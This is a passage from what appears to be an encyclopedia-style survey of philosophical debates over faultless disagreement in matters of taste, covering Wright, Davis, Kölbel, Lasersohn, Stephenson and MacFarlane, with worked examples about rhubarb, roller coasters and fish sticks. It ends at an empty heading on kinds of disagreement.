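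The intuitionist response is most successful on sustainability. Wright thinks people in a deadlocked dispute lose confidence because they think that somebody is mistaken and "it could as well be me". That thought starts from "either Ann or Ben is mistaken", which the intuitionist declines to assert, so an onlooker has no grounds for urging either of them to back down.

Disputes about matters other than taste can be sustainable too. Two scientists may defend rival theories that fit the evidence equally well. Each may reasonably keep their theory, because giving it up without a replacement would leave science worse off, but at least one of the theories is false. Wright answers that the scientists have a practical excuse for ignoring a real mistake, whereas Ann and Ben have been given no reason to think either of them is mistaken.

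That answer relies on a weak sense of faultlessness, much like the one Wright had settled for in 1996, on which nobody has an impartial reason to insist that Ann or Ben is mistaken. Wright thinks this does not concede too much to a realist who believes in hidden facts about deliciousness. An intuitionist in mathematics can deny that there is a realm of numbers that settles every question, without denying excluded middle, and an intuitionist about taste can likewise deny that there are hidden facts about rhubarb. But such an intuitionist still cannot accommodate the belief that neither party is wrong, because an onlooker who held it would disagree with both Ann and Ben, and so count them both as mistaken.

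### Kölbel's objection and parity

Kölbel doubted that taste belongs with Goldbach's conjecture. People can easily decide whether sardines are tasty by eating one. If that question isn't a quandary, he asked, how can it be a quandary whether someone has made a mistake about it?

Wright had already noted that people who dispute a question need not find it a quandary, and replied in 2006 that the comparison concerns whole classes of statement. We may have firm opinions about many foods, but nothing guarantees that every question of taste has a best opinion. If there were such a guarantee, one side would be right in every dispute of taste.

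This is a good defense of the logic, because we can reason with excluded middle in an area only if it holds for all statements there, and a few easy cases don't show that it does. The defense is less helpful to Ann. Her opinion about rhubarb implies that Ben is mistaken, and therefore that either Ann or Ben is mistaken, which is the statement the intuitionist withholds. Wright accepts this and says that anyone with a definite view about rhubarb should accept the "either–or" statement. They accept it because of their view of rhubarb, so it doesn't commit them to realism about taste. But then only people with no opinion about rhubarb can decline to say that someone is wrong, and that excludes most people who have eaten it.

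Parity fails for the same reason. On the ordinary view, Ann can dislike rhubarb and still think Ben's opinion is as good as her own. On the intuitionist account, she thinks his opinion is false, and the account does not explain how a false opinion could be as good as a true one. Wright conceded in 2021 that the account cannot meet the demand for parity. His 2006 paper had already ended by exploring a form of relativism on which P could be true for Ann and false for Ben.

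Kölbel strongly criticized the intuitionist response because the intuitionist cannot deny a realist's claim that Ann or Ben is mistaken, and can only remain silent. He thought the older position, that one of them is wrong but not to blame, at least explains how a dispute about taste differs from a miscount.

### Davis's defense of blameless error

Davis calls that older position divergentism. Davis's *An Alternative to Relativism* defended it for moral disputes in 2010. He offered it to people who think that moral judgments can be true or false and who reject relativism, but who suspect that some moral disagreements would survive even if everyone had all the facts and reasoned well. In 2015 Davis argued that Wright had given up the view too soon. He thinks Wright was moved by something close to conciliationism, the view that people should become less confident when someone equally well placed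 disagrees with them.

Davis distinguishes "cognition mistakes", such as breaking a basic rule of inference, from "bare mistakes", in which a person is wrong although their thinking breaks no such rule. John Rawls listed reasons why conscientious people reach different conclusions, such as giving different weight to the same considerations, and Davis classes most of these as sources of bare mistakes. He expects bare mistakes in subjects like ethics, where nothing independent of human beings and their practices makes the statements true, but not on a question like whether there is life on Mars, where the facts would lead any two people with all the relevant information to the same answer.

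Kölbel had asked how a flawless thinker could end up with a false belief. If no evidence was missing and no step was faulty, it is unclear what makes the belief false, or why a careful thinker formed it. Davis replies that a related demand for explanation is excessive. When someone reasons badly, we point to where the reasoning went wrong, and nobody expects us to explain why the person reasoned that way. That reply may work for ethics, where people base their opinions on arguments, some of them bad. But Ann and Ben have no arguments about the rhubarb. They tasted it and only one of them liked it, so we cannot point to a mistake in reasoning.

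Shapiro and Taschek raise a further difficulty. Wright thinks that most people who call a dispute about taste faultless also deny that there are unknowable facts about taste. But if the truth about rhubarb is knowable, whichever of Ann and Ben is wrong has missed something knowable and so has a cognitive shortcoming. Davis remarks that Wright's intuitionist reply shows only that we cannot rule out divergentism, not that it is true.

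Sustainability is the hardest of the four demands for divergentism to meet, because on this view one of the two opinions is false. Wright argued in 2006 that it makes no difference if the mistake is blameless, because for all Ann can tell, the false opinion may be hers. Davis allows that in ordinary conditions disagreement between equals can be a reason to suspend belief. He denies this for ideal conditions, where by his definition people can be sure that faultless thinking reliably leads to the truth. But a reliable method can still fail, and if Ann and Ben have both thought faultlessly, it has led one of them to a false opinion. To keep their opinions, each would need some reason to think that the other was mistaken.

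## Truth relative to a perspective or a judge: Kölbel and Lasersohn, 2002 to 2007

Divergentists and intuitionists both accept the Simple Deduction and try to soften its conclusion. Kölbel thinks that one of its premises is wrong. To conclude that Ben or Ann is mistaken, the deduction relies on the principle that it is a mistake to believe what is not true. Kölbel replaces this with the principle that it is a mistake to believe what is not true in one's own perspective. Ann and Ben can then contradict each other over rhubarb while each believes something true in their own perspective. Kölbel defended this relativism at book length in *Truth Without Objectivity* (2002). The linguist Peter Lasersohn reached a very similar view in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005), mostly before learning of the book, while looking for rules that would give the meaning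 of sentences like "roller coasters are fun".

### The replies that Kölbel rejects

Kölbel sorts replies to the proof by what they give up. Realists give up the idea that nobody is at fault. The bluntest realists say that someone is wrong about sardines, whether or not anybody can find out who, and so cannot explain why people treat such a dispute differently from a dispute over a count. Kölbel classes divergentists and intuitionists as realists who try to explain the difference, and thinks that neither group succeeds.

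A contextualist gives up the disagreement instead. On the simplest version, Olivia believes only that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity believes only that she herself does not. Kölbel replies that believing that Matisse is better differs from believing that one prefers him. Suppose that Olivia believes both on Monday, but after looking at more paintings on Tuesday she no longer thinks Matisse is better. She will then say that Monday's belief about the painters was false and Monday's belief about her own preference was true. She could not be right about this if the two beliefs had the same content.

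Kölbel argues that expressivists cannot keep both the disagreement and the faultlessness by denying that judgments of taste are true or false. If such judgments have no logical relations, as Ayer held, then Bob and Paul are not disagreeing about Grace Kelly. If they do have logical relations, as Blackburn held, then the proof that one of the two men is mistaken does not need the word "true". It can use the rule that if not-p, it is a mistake to believe p.

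### Discretionary contents

The philosopher Huw Price had argued that a community without this rule for assertion would be badly off. If a claim and its denial gave nobody a reason to suspect an error, people would have little motive to argue, and arguing is how they share evidence and catch each other's mistakes. Price thought that any such community would soon adopt the rule. Kölbel agrees that the rule is what usually makes argument worthwhile, but he thinks the most sensible language would apply it only to some subjects.

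Kölbel thinks that our language already works like this, and that we learn which subjects allow faultless disagreement as we learn to talk. A teacher will correct a child who miscounts the chairs in a classroom, but a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will usually still let a child call it delicious. Kölbel calls propositions about which competent speakers may differ in this way discretionary. There are still rules for believing them. For example, a child who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no inclination to eat any, even in normal conditions, has not mastered the word.

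That link with eating also explains why a language would have discretionary contents. If believing that sardines are tasty goes with being motivated to eat them, and sardines suit some people and not others, it would be crazy to require everyone to share the belief.

Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, objects that Kölbel does too little to establish faultless disagreement. Kölbel defines a non-objective subject as one where disagreement need not involve error, so non-objective subjects allow faultless disagreement by definition, and he still has to show that any such subjects exist. His example of the teacher and the ice cream does not settle the matter, because a teacher would be just as tolerant if "delicious", when the child says it, meant "delicious to me".

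### The new norm and the proof

One could restrict the rule to propositions that are not discretionary. Kölbel rejects this because it would leave people free to believe that sardines are tasty when they are not. Each person tries to avoid false beliefs about food, but a belief that is correct for one person may be incorrect for another.

He therefore introduces perspectives. A perspective is a function that assigns truth values to propositions, and each thinker possesses one. The new norm, which he applies to all propositions for the sake of uniformity, is:

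A person is mistaken in believing a proposition if it is untrue in that person's perspective.

In the fourth line of the Simple Deduction, we suppose that rhubarb is disgusting, as Ann thinks, and in the fifth we conclude that Ben is making a mistake. Under the new norm, Ben is mistaken only if his belief is untrue in his own perspective. The supposition alone does not establish that, so the fifth line no longer follows.

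Supposing that rhubarb is disgusting in Ben's perspective does not repair the deduction. If it is, then Ben is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption that nobody is. So rhubarb is not disgusting in Ben's perspective. But for Ann to be mistaken, which is the seventh line, rhubarb would also have to be not disgusting in her perspective, and the deduction doesn't show this.

The repaired argument would work if Ann and Ben were disagreeing about the number of chairs, provided that their perspectives had to agree about chairs. Whatever was untrue in Ben's perspective would then be untrue in Ann's, so they could not both be faultless. The same norm can therefore rule out faultless disagreement about chairs and allow it about rhubarb. Unlike Wright's intuitionist, someone who accepts this account does not have to give up classical logic.

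### Whose perspective is whose

The account now depends on what determines which perspective a person possesses, since Ann could never be wrong about anything if she could simply choose hers. In *Truth Without Objectivity*, Kölbel said that he could not explicitly define what it is to possess a perspective, and compared perspectives to the theoretical entities of physics, which are accepted because of what they explain. Richard Fumerton (2003) objected to this in his review of the book. Edmund Gettier's cases show that a justified true belief must meet some further condition to be knowledge, and philosophers have long looked for that condition. Fumerton imagines a philosopher who calls it being "Gettier-shielded" and defines this only as whatever turns a justified true belief into knowledge, which nobody would consider progress.

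The 2003 paper adds that the rules for forming beliefs limit which perspective a person can have. Suppose it is a mistake to call a food tasty if it tends to cause a certain unpleasant response in you. Then someone who tends to respond that way to anchovies cannot possess a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. Another rule is that if one person is right that the room contains 25 chairs, nobody else can be right to deny it. So no two people can possess perspectives that differ on whether the room contains 25 chairs.

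This answers the charge that perspectives are mysterious, but it also means that a person's perspective cannot independently explain why a belief is mistaken. The rules determine when a belief is mistaken, and the perspective only reflects the result. Anyone who doubts that the rules for "tasty" let people differ will not be persuaded by hearing that people have different perspectives.

Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, later stated the rules more exactly. He proposes that, for a large class of concepts, it is correct for a person to apply the concept to an object if and only if that person is disposed to have a certain response to the object under favorable conditions. The response is amusement for "funny" and a kind of pleasure for "beautiful".

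Color seems to fit this pattern too, because we call things red when they look a certain way to us. Kölbel keeps color objective by specifying the response differently, for example as the experience that a listed set of standard red things causes in good conditions. It then follows from the concept that competent judges in good conditions will call roughly the same things red. Nothing in the concept of funniness ensures such agreement, so two people with different senses of humor can both apply it correctly.

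The condition about favorable circumstances allows for ordinary mistakes. People who are drunk, distracted, prejudiced or without their glasses may misjudge what would please them. People may also reason badly from general knowledge, as when someone who usually enjoys a certain blend of coffee calls a cup delicious before tasting it and is wrong. Bob made the same sort of mistake because he misremembered Mai Zetterling.

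A harder case is an opinion that seems wrong no matter who holds it, such as that rotten eggs are delicious. Kölbel thinks that we are condemning the taste that would make the opinion correct. Someone who says it without enjoying rotten eggs has misapplied the word. If they do enjoy them, they have applied "delicious" correctly but have a taste that we think nobody should have. Hume would have called some such opinions absurd in themselves, and readers who agree with him will find it hard to accept that they can be correct for anyone.

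Kölbel became more cautious about how far the view extends. In 2002 his examples had included the badness of cheating on one's spouse. By 2020 he saw an important difference between "beautiful" and moral words. We can readily grant that someone else correctly calls a thing beautiful while refusing to call it beautiful ourselves, but it is very odd to do the same with a moral word.

### Lasersohn on content and truth value

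Students in introductory courses used to ask Lasersohn how a sentence could have truth conditions if it was only a matter of opinion. His quick answer was to compare it to "My name is Peter Lasersohn", which is true when he says it and false when almost anybody else does. He later decided that the comparison was misleading.

David Kaplan's theory of words like "I" gives a reason to think that "fun" does not contain a hidden "for me". Kaplan separates the character of a sentence, the rule that every speaker of the language knows, from its content, which is what someone says with it on a particular occasion. When John and Mary each say "I am a doctor", the character is the same, but John's content is about John and Mary's is about Mary. Disagreement depends on content. If John says "I'm a doctor", Mary cannot sensibly reply "No, I'm not", though she can reply "No, you're not". If "fun" had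 a hidden "for me", "No, it isn't fun" should be just as odd a reply to "This is fun", but it is a perfectly good one.

Lasersohn considers and rejects several ways to adjust the hidden element. One is that "fun" means fun for a group that includes both speakers. Then Mary, who hates the ride, can refute John's claim that it is fun. But if she speaks first and says that it isn't fun, John has no grounds for answering "Oh, yes it is!", since she knows that it isn't fun for everyone in the group. Another is that the ride is fun if most of the group enjoy it, but John could hardly change Mary's mind by showing her a survey. Nor can "fun" mean fun for people in general, since someone happily cataloging a paper clip collection can say "This is fun!" while knowing that nobody else would enjoy it. These problems led Lasersohn to look for a different kind of account, though contextualists have since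 developed subtler proposals.

In Kaplan's theory, context also supplies the world and time at which a content is evaluated. A content can be true in one possible world and false in another, or true at one time and false at another. In his formal system, "John is a doctor" has the same content before and after John qualifies, and only its truth value changes. Lasersohn adds an individual, whom he calls the judge, so that a content is true or false relative to a world, a time and a judge. Philosophers of language call such a list an index, which can be written ⟨w, t, j⟩.

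The rules for "fun" are then short:

- At ⟨w, t, j⟩, "fun" applies to the things that are fun for j in world w at time t.
- At ⟨w, t, j⟩, "fun for John" applies to the things that are fun for John in world w at time t, whoever j is.

The phrase "for John" replaces the judge with John. Lasersohn adds a rule that changing the judge makes no difference for expressions such as "doctor" and "contains pork".

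### "Roller coasters are fun" for two judges

Suppose that in the actual world w, at the present time t, John enjoys roller coasters and Mary hates them.

1. The content of "roller coasters are fun" is the set of all indices ⟨w′, t′, x⟩ such that roller coasters are fun for x in w′ at t′. The speaker does not come into this, so John and Mary express the same content if they both use the sentence.
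2. Take John as judge. Roller coasters are fun for John, so ⟨w, t, John⟩ is in the set and the content is true.
3. Take Mary as judge, and leave the world and time alone. Roller coasters are not fun for Mary, so ⟨w, t, Mary⟩ is not in the set and the same content is false.
4. The content of "roller coasters are not fun" is the set of all the remaining indices. It includes ⟨w, t, Mary⟩ but not ⟨w, t, John⟩.
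5. No index is in both sets. Two contents contradict each other, by Lasersohn's definition, when there is no index at which both are true, so these two do.

If John now says that roller coasters are fun and Mary says that they are not, each says something true with the speaker as judge, and the contents are contradictory. Adding a "for" phrase gives a different pattern:

| Sentence | With John as judge | With Mary as judge |
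|---|---|---|
| Roller coasters are fun | true | false |
| Roller coasters are not fun | false | true |
| Roller coasters are fun for John | true | true |
| Roller coasters are fun for Mary | false | false |

"Roller coasters are fun" and "roller coasters are fun for John" have the same truth value when John is the judge, so a contextualist might think that John means the same by both. But when Mary replies "No, they aren't," she contradicts only the first, because she knows that John enjoys them.

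Lasersohn's rules do not determine which words should depend on a judge. He considers testing whether a word can take a "for" phrase, but "bake" can too, as in "John baked a cake for Mary", and he knows of no purely grammatical way to pick out the relevant use of "for". He suspects that philosophers will have to argue about each word separately. Kölbel's rules about learning and correcting are one way to do that.

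It is also not obvious that the extra item should be a person. A referee gave Lasersohn the sentence "Wine is tasty, even though no one likes it", which might seem true of a world where everybody has terrible taste. The sentence can never be true if the judges are persons, but it can be true if the extra item is a set of standards, which may exist even if nobody accepts them. Lasersohn had no clear intuition about the example and kept persons as judges, partly because standards would complicate his treatment of belief.

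### Who the judge is

Lasersohn says that the facts about an utterance, including the speaker's intentions, do not settle who the judge is. Anyone who evaluates a remark has to take up some point of view. If the judge were always the speaker, John's remark would have an absolute truth value, even though its content would not. Since John enjoys roller coasters, his remark would be true for Mary as much as for him, which Lasersohn wants to avoid.

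People most often judge from their own perspective, which Lasersohn calls an autocentric perspective. John relies on his own enjoyment when he calls the ride fun, and Mary relies on hers when she decides whether what he said is true.

Sometimes people take an exocentric perspective, using someone else as the judge. If someone asks John how two-year-old Bill liked the amusement park, he might say that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was a little too scary. He is right about the merry-go-round if it was fun for Bill. Someone who says "Come on! It'll be fun!" is promising fun for the person they are trying to persuade. Novelists do something similar when they report a character's thoughts without saying "he thought". In a passage about John's plans for a Saturday, "roller coasters were fun, but it cost a lot to get in" gives John's opinion, not the novelist's.

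Lasersohn also describes an acentric perspective, which takes nobody as judge. From this perspective, "roller coasters are fun" has a content but no truth value, and nobody could be justified in asserting it.

### Stephenson on belief reports and "might"

John's remark about the merry-go-round complicates reports of belief, because he can believe that the ride was fun without believing that he would have enjoyed it himself. Lasersohn therefore treats believing as a relation among a person, a content and a context that supplies a judge. In *Comments on Lasersohn*, MacFarlane (2006) doubts this, because if "believe" had a place for a judge, we would expect speakers to fill it explicitly sometimes, and they don't. A bystander could also take the autocentric view and say, "John is wrong. Merry-go-rounds are never fun," but that would be a misunderstanding, since John was only talking about Bill.

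In *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Stephenson (2007) develops a different treatment by comparing "tasty" with "might". "It might be raining" means roughly that rain is compatible with what is known, but it is hard to say who has to know it. Suppose Mary asks where Bill is. Sam says, "He might be in his office", and Sue answers, "No, he can't be. He never works on Fridays." Sam speaks properly if what he knows is compatible with Bill being there, and Sue speaks properly given what she knows. Yet Sue rejects what Sam said, just as she might reject his claim that a cake is tasty.

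Stephenson therefore lets "might" depend on the judge too. "It might be raining" is true at ⟨w, t, j⟩ if it is raining in some world compatible with what j knows in w at t.

The two words do not behave alike in every way. A man who watches his cat devour a new brand of food can say "Oh good, the new cat food is tasty" without meaning that he would eat it. Now suppose that his dog attacks a bowl of ordinary dog food with the enthusiasm it usually saves for table scraps. The man knows what is in the bowl, and he can't say "That might be table scraps" to mean that, for all the dog knows, it is. Stephenson accounts for the difference with three changes to Lasersohn's theory:

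- "Tasty" and "fun" have a place for the person whose taste matters. A silent pronoun can fill it, referring to someone such as the cat, or a silent element called PROJ can, which stands for the judge.
- "Might" has a similar place for the person whose knowledge matters, but only PROJ can fill it.
- "Think" always makes the thinker the judge of whatever follows it.

On these rules, "Sue thinks this cake is tasty", with PROJ, is true if the cake tastes good to Sue in every world compatible with her beliefs. Since Sue can hardly be wrong about how it tastes to her, the sentence is in effect true if the cake tastes good to her. "Sue thinks it might be raining" is true if rain is compatible with what Sue believes. With a silent pronoun referring to Bill, "John thinks the merry-go-round was fun" reports an ordinary belief about Bill, and "think" needs no third argument place.

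The silent pronoun also explains a restriction on how people can disagree. If one person says that the cat food is tasty, meaning tasty to the cat, a second person can answer "No, it isn't!" only to deny that the cat likes it. On Lasersohn's theory the two remarks have contradictory contents whichever judge each speaker has in mind, so he would need a further rule to exclude replies based on anyone else's taste. Stephenson doesn't need one, because "tasty to the cat" and "tasty" with PROJ have different contents.

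One example seems to contradict the claim about "might". A woman preparing a surprise party for Bill sees the bus he often takes and hides in the bushes, while Bill and a friend secretly watch her. The friend asks why she is hiding, and Bill says, "I might be on that bus." Some speakers accept this remark even though Bill knows he isn't on the bus. Stephenson suggests that the remark is short for "She is hiding because I might be on that bus", and that "because" can make the woman the judge, as "think" would. She leaves open why other speakers reject the remark.

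### Contradiction without disagreement

Suppose that someone in Oslo thinks that it is raining and someone in Cairo thinks that it is not. We could describe their beliefs with contents that leave out the place. "It is raining" would then be a single content, true in Oslo and false in Cairo, and the two people would believe contradictory contents. But they don't disagree, because each belief concerns the weather where the believer is, and each person could accept that the other was right. If the truth of John's opinion of roller coasters depends only on John's taste, and the truth of Mary's only on hers, it is hard to see why they disagree any more than the people in Oslo and Cairo do.

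MacFarlane illustrates the point with times. At 8 a.m. Abe says "The sun is up", and at 11 p.m. Ben says "The sun is not up". In Kaplan's system these contents contradict each other, since there is no world and time at which both are true. But Abe and Ben don't disagree, so this is not a case of faultless disagreement.

MacFarlane then describes a theory he calls nonindexical contextualism, which has the same contents as Lasersohn's and in which an assertion is correct if its content is true with the speaker as judge. On that theory John and Mary could each call the other's assertion correct, and they would no more be disagreeing than Abe and Ben. He concludes that whether people disagree depends not only on the contents of their assertions but also on whose taste decides whether an assertion is correct.

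This is more of a problem for Kölbel than for Lasersohn. Kölbel's norm tells Mary to believe what is true in her perspective and John to believe what is true in his, which sounds very much like the theory MacFarlane invented to show what goes wrong. Fumerton had already raised the objection in a review of Kölbel's book. Two people do not disagree if one says a man is tall compared with his neighbors and the other says he is short for a professional basketball player. Fumerton argues that if truth is relative to a perspective as being tall is relative to a group, there is no disagreement at all, and so no disagreement without error.

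Dugas argues that Kölbel's view fails the standard he sets for contextualists. Kölbel objects that contextualists lose the disagreement because they allow both parties' beliefs to be true, and contradictory contents cannot be true together. But on his view too, John's belief and Mary's can both be true, each in its own perspective. The relativist can reply that contents contradict each other if no single perspective makes both of them true, and no perspective does this for John's and Mary's. But the same holds for Abe's and Ben's contents, with times in place of perspectives. The definition of contradiction is acceptable, but it does not show that John and Mary disagree.

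### The relativists' answers

Kölbel (2003) compares perspectives with possible worlds. A proposition can be true in one world and false in another, but people who talk to each other are always in the same world. They can have different perspectives, though, and he thinks this is what allows them to contradict each other without either being mistaken. The comparison explains why neither is mistaken, but not why they still disagree. If someone in Oslo says on the telephone "It's raining" and someone in Cairo replies "It isn't raining", each describing the local weather, they don't disagree.

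A better answer appeals to what people do when they assert something. Dugas discusses a dilemma that Sven Rosenkranz posed for Kölbel. If Ann presents "rhubarb is disgusting" as true relative to her own perspective, Ben has nothing to object to. If she presents it as true for everyone, they disagree, but at least one of them is mistaken. Dugas thinks Kölbel can escape by borrowing a reply from MacFarlane. On this reply, Ann does put the proposition forward as true for herself, but "for herself" describes her act of asserting it and is not part of what she asserts, so Ben can still reject what she asserts.

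Kölbel later gave an account of this kind, on which to assert something is to propose that the others in the conversation accept it for the purposes of the conversation. They can veto the proposal by denying what was asserted. Someone who calls a painting beautiful asks the others to treat it as beautiful, whereas someone who says "it's my favorite painting" asks them only to accept a fact about the speaker. The telephone call is different from the beauty case, because a caller who reports rain in Oslo doesn't ask anyone to accept that it is raining in Cairo.

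Stephenson had worked out a similar idea in detail, starting from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation. In that theory, the common ground is the set of possibilities that the participants treat as open, and an assertion proposes to remove those in which the asserted content is false. For every possibility in the common ground, Stephenson takes the judge to be the whole group in the conversation. Sam may assert that the cake is tasty as long as it tastes good to him. If nobody objects, the group accepts that it tastes good to all of them. Sue, who finds it horrible, has good reason to object, and her own taste entitles her to do so. Both have then spoken properly, though the group can accept neither proposal.

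This gives Sam and Sue something to disagree about, but it has two limits. First, the group seems to take over the judge's role. The linguist Elizabeth Coppock, who replaces judges with "outlooks" that behave more like possible worlds, argues that once a theory of judges explains why claims about taste matter to a whole group, the judge no longer has a purpose. Second, proposals need a conversation. Olivia could disagree with a critic who died before she was born, though neither would have proposed anything to the other.

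Lasersohn admits that there is no fact that Mary and John are disagreeing about. He says they disagree because no single coherent perspective can include both of their claims. To assert or accept either claim, a person must take some perspective, and must then reject the other claim or be inconsistent. This explanation does not depend on conversation, and it fits the critic as well as Mary. It also separates the case from Abe's and Ben's, because Ben does not judge Abe's morning remark by whether the sun is up at 11 p.m., whereas Mary does judge John's remark by her own taste. MacFarlane agrees that this secures the disagreement. Lasersohn says that more is needed to explain a disagreement "without substance". His *Subjectivity and Perspective in Truth-theoretic Semantics* (2017) develops the approach into an explicit grammar with a theory of how people use such sentences.

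In *The evidence for relativism* (2009), Kölbel reviewed four kinds of evidence for relativism and conceded that a sophisticated contextualism could accommodate all four. He concluded that the evidence favors these two views over their rivals but does not decide between them. In 2020 he stated his account of taste in a way that does not depend on whether Ann and Ben believe one proposition or two. This makes the account easier to accept, but faultless disagreement as he defined it in 2003 requires a single proposition.

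Even if Lasersohn has secured the disagreement, it is not clear that he has kept the idea that both sides are equally good. If Mary judges by her own taste, John's claim is false. If she judges by his, his claim is true but hers is false. If she takes the bird's-eye view, neither claim is true or false. There is no perspective from which she can say that both are true. She can still say that each is true for the person who made it, but the contextualist can say that too. Wright raises a related objection in his *Essays on Relativism*. He argues that a person who judges the other view false should regard their own as superior, but someone who treats a disagreement about rhubarb as a mere difference in taste does not.

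Boghossian argued that anyone who judges that rhubarb is disgusting must judge that people who deny it are mistaken. Kölbel has a partial reply, because, as Dugas points out, he holds that whether Ben has made a mistake depends on Ben's perspective. Ann can therefore think that Ben's belief is false and that he was right to hold it. Many people will find this strange, because calling a belief false is normally a way of saying that its holder has made a mistake. We also need to know why Ann should judge the belief by her own perspective but the believer by Ben's. MacFarlane thought that this choice would be easier to see if the theory distinguished two concrete situations, the one in which a person makes a claim and the one from which someone assesses it.

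## MacFarlane's relativism, 2003 to 2016

MacFarlane first separated the two situations for claims about the future. Suppose someone says that it will rain tomorrow, when nothing yet settles whether it will. The claim is not true as assessed today, but if it rains, it is true as assessed tomorrow. MacFarlane published a theory of such claims in 2003 and later extended the idea to taste, knowledge, and what might be or ought to be the case. *Assessment Sensitivity* (MacFarlane 2014) brings these applications together. In it, MacFarlane recalls that he once thought relativism about truth was hopelessly confused. He still believes in an objective world that science can describe, and thinks that only some of our talk is relative.

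Limiting the claim in this way protects it from the oldest objection, that relativism refutes itself. Anyone who says that all truth is relative has to say whether that statement is true for everyone. A relativist about taste, who says only that claims of taste are true relative to a taste, can answer that this statement is true for everyone because it is not a claim of taste.

### Contexts of use and contexts of assessment

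A context of use is a possible situation in which someone uses a sentence, and a context of assessment is a possible situation in which someone assesses that use. An assertion has one context of use but any number of contexts of assessment, because anyone might assess it at any later time. None of these contexts of assessment is the correct one, and the speaker cannot select one by having it in mind.

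MacFarlane illustrates the difference with an invented word, "noy". It works like "now", except that it refers to the time at which someone assesses the sentence. Suppose Jim is hungry at noon but not at two. If someone says at noon "Jim is hungry now", the remark is true whenever we assess it. If they say "Jim is hungry noy", the remark is true as assessed at noon and false as assessed at two. No language seems to have such a word, and it is hard to find a use for one, but it is clear how it would work.

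An expression is assessment-sensitive if what it applies to depends on some feature of the context of assessment. A sentence or proposition is assessment-sensitive if its truth value depends on such a feature. MacFarlane defines relativism about truth as the view that a language could contain assessment-sensitive expressions. Whether English contains any is partly an empirical question.

This definition puts the line in a different place from Lasersohn's index. MacFarlane thinks that a theory can make truth relative to a judge or a taste without being relativist, because such a theory still has to determine whose taste matters for an actual remark. One could choose God's taste, in which case every claim about taste would be simply true or false. One could choose the speaker's taste, which gives non-indexical contextualism. The theory becomes relativist only if one chooses the assessor's taste:

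"Fish sticks are tasty" is true as used in context c1 and assessed from context c2 if and only if fish sticks, as they are in c1, suit the taste of the assessor in c2.

### Changing one's mind about fish sticks

The example of fish sticks comes from MacFarlane's childhood, when he told his mother they were tasty. He has since eaten more widely and no longer likes them. If someone reminded him of the remark, he would take it back. He would not say that fish sticks used to be tasty, because that would suggest their flavor had changed. Nor would he say he had only meant that they were tasty to him, since as a boy he thought he was disagreeing with adults who said they weren't.

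On the simplest contextualist theory, the boy asserted that fish sticks were tasty to him. That was true and is compatible with the man's present opinion, so the man has nothing to take back. MacFarlane compares this to the case of Sam, who says in Phoenix that any local hardware store sells swamp coolers, a type of air conditioner. The next day, in Boston, Sam says that nobody around there sells them. It would be odd for Sam to withdraw the first remark, because "local" meant local to Phoenix.

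The non-indexical contextualist agrees with the relativist that the boy asserted what the man denies, that fish sticks are tasty. But on this theory the boy's own taste settles whether his assertion was accurate, and he liked them, so it was. The man may still say "what I said then is false", because the everyday word "false" follows the schema for "true", and he now thinks that fish sticks are not tasty. But this no more shows that the boy's assertion was inaccurate than calling the content "it is night" false in the morning shows that someone who asserted it at midnight was wrong.

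On MacFarlane's theory, the assertion is true as assessed from the boy's context and false as assessed from the man's. It was also false all along as assessed by any adult who disliked fish sticks.

| Theory | What the boy asserted | Assessed by the boy | Assessed by the man | Must the man retract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | that fish sticks are tasty to him | accurate | accurate | no |
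| Non-indexical contextualism | that fish sticks are tasty | accurate | accurate | no |
| Relativism | that fish sticks are tasty | accurate | inaccurate | yes |

The man judges the food that the boy was talking about. If the manufacturer had changed the recipe and the man disliked only the new version, he would have no reason to retract.

MacFarlane also uses agreement to argue against contextualism. Suppose that Sal and Sam both like raisins, but each believes that the other doesn't. They seem to agree that raisins are tasty. But they don't agree that raisins are tasty to Sal, since Sam doesn't believe that. Nor do they agree that raisins are tasty to Sam, or to both of them.

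### The rules for assertion and retraction

Someone could know when sentences are true at a pair of contexts and still not understand what it means to call them true. MacFarlane takes this point from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who compared truth to winning at chess. A Martian who knew exactly which positions count as wins, but thought that players try to avoid them, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, we understand truth partly by knowing what it has to do with making assertions. MacFarlane suggests that the link is a rule that speakers must assert only what is true in their context. He thinks that an act counts as an assertion only if this rule applies to it, though people can break the rule, just as a tennis player can serve illegally.

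A relativist has to find a place for the assessor in this rule. MacFarlane considers letting the rule itself vary from one context of assessment to another, but that would be as puzzling as relative truth. It would be like saying that a single pass in a televised football game was legal as assessed from America and illegal as assessed from Australia. Another option is to require truth as assessed from every context, but then nobody could properly call anything tasty. Requiring truth from at least one context would allow people to call almost anything tasty. The most promising option is to use the speaker's own context:

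Reflexive Truth Rule: in context c1, a person may assert p only if p is true as used at and assessed from c1.

This fits how people talk. We call a food tasty if we have tried it and like it. It would be bizarre to say, "I've never been able to stand durian. Might it be tasty?"

But the rule doesn't distinguish relativism from its rivals. For any theory on which truth depends on the assessor, we can construct another that always assesses an assertion from the context in which the speaker made it. The two theories give exactly the same advice about what to assert, and the second is not relativist. MacFarlane therefore adds a rule about what speakers must do later:

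Under MacFarlane's Retraction Rule, a person in context c2 must retract an earlier assertion of p made in c1 if p is untrue as used at c1 and assessed from c2.

A boy who likes fish sticks may call them tasty, but if he no longer likes them as a man, he has to retract the remark. Retracting an assertion means withdrawing it, as one might revoke a promise or cancel an order. As MacFarlane points out in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright*, this need not be an admission of fault, so the man can withdraw the remark without thinking that he shouldn't have made it as a boy.

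MacFarlane's earlier work relied on challenges as well as retraction. *Relativism and Disagreement* (MacFarlane 2006) adapts Robert Brandom's idea that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it against legitimate challenges or withdrawing it. A challenger needs grounds for thinking that the assertion is inaccurate as assessed from the challenger's context, and the speaker replies by showing that it is accurate as assessed from the speaker's. Both can succeed, so an argument about taste can continue until the participants lose interest.

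Under the two rules, people may assert things they expect to retract. MacFarlane describes Sam, who has only ever eaten supermarket apples and signs up for a four-week tasting course. The instructor promises that his tastes will be completely different by the end. On the first day, the instructor gives him four apples and asks which is the tastiest. Sam will name the one he likes best, even though his taste is about to change. If "tastiest" referred to some objective property, or to what a better-educated Sam would enjoy, his confidence would be hard to explain.

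### Four kinds of disagreement

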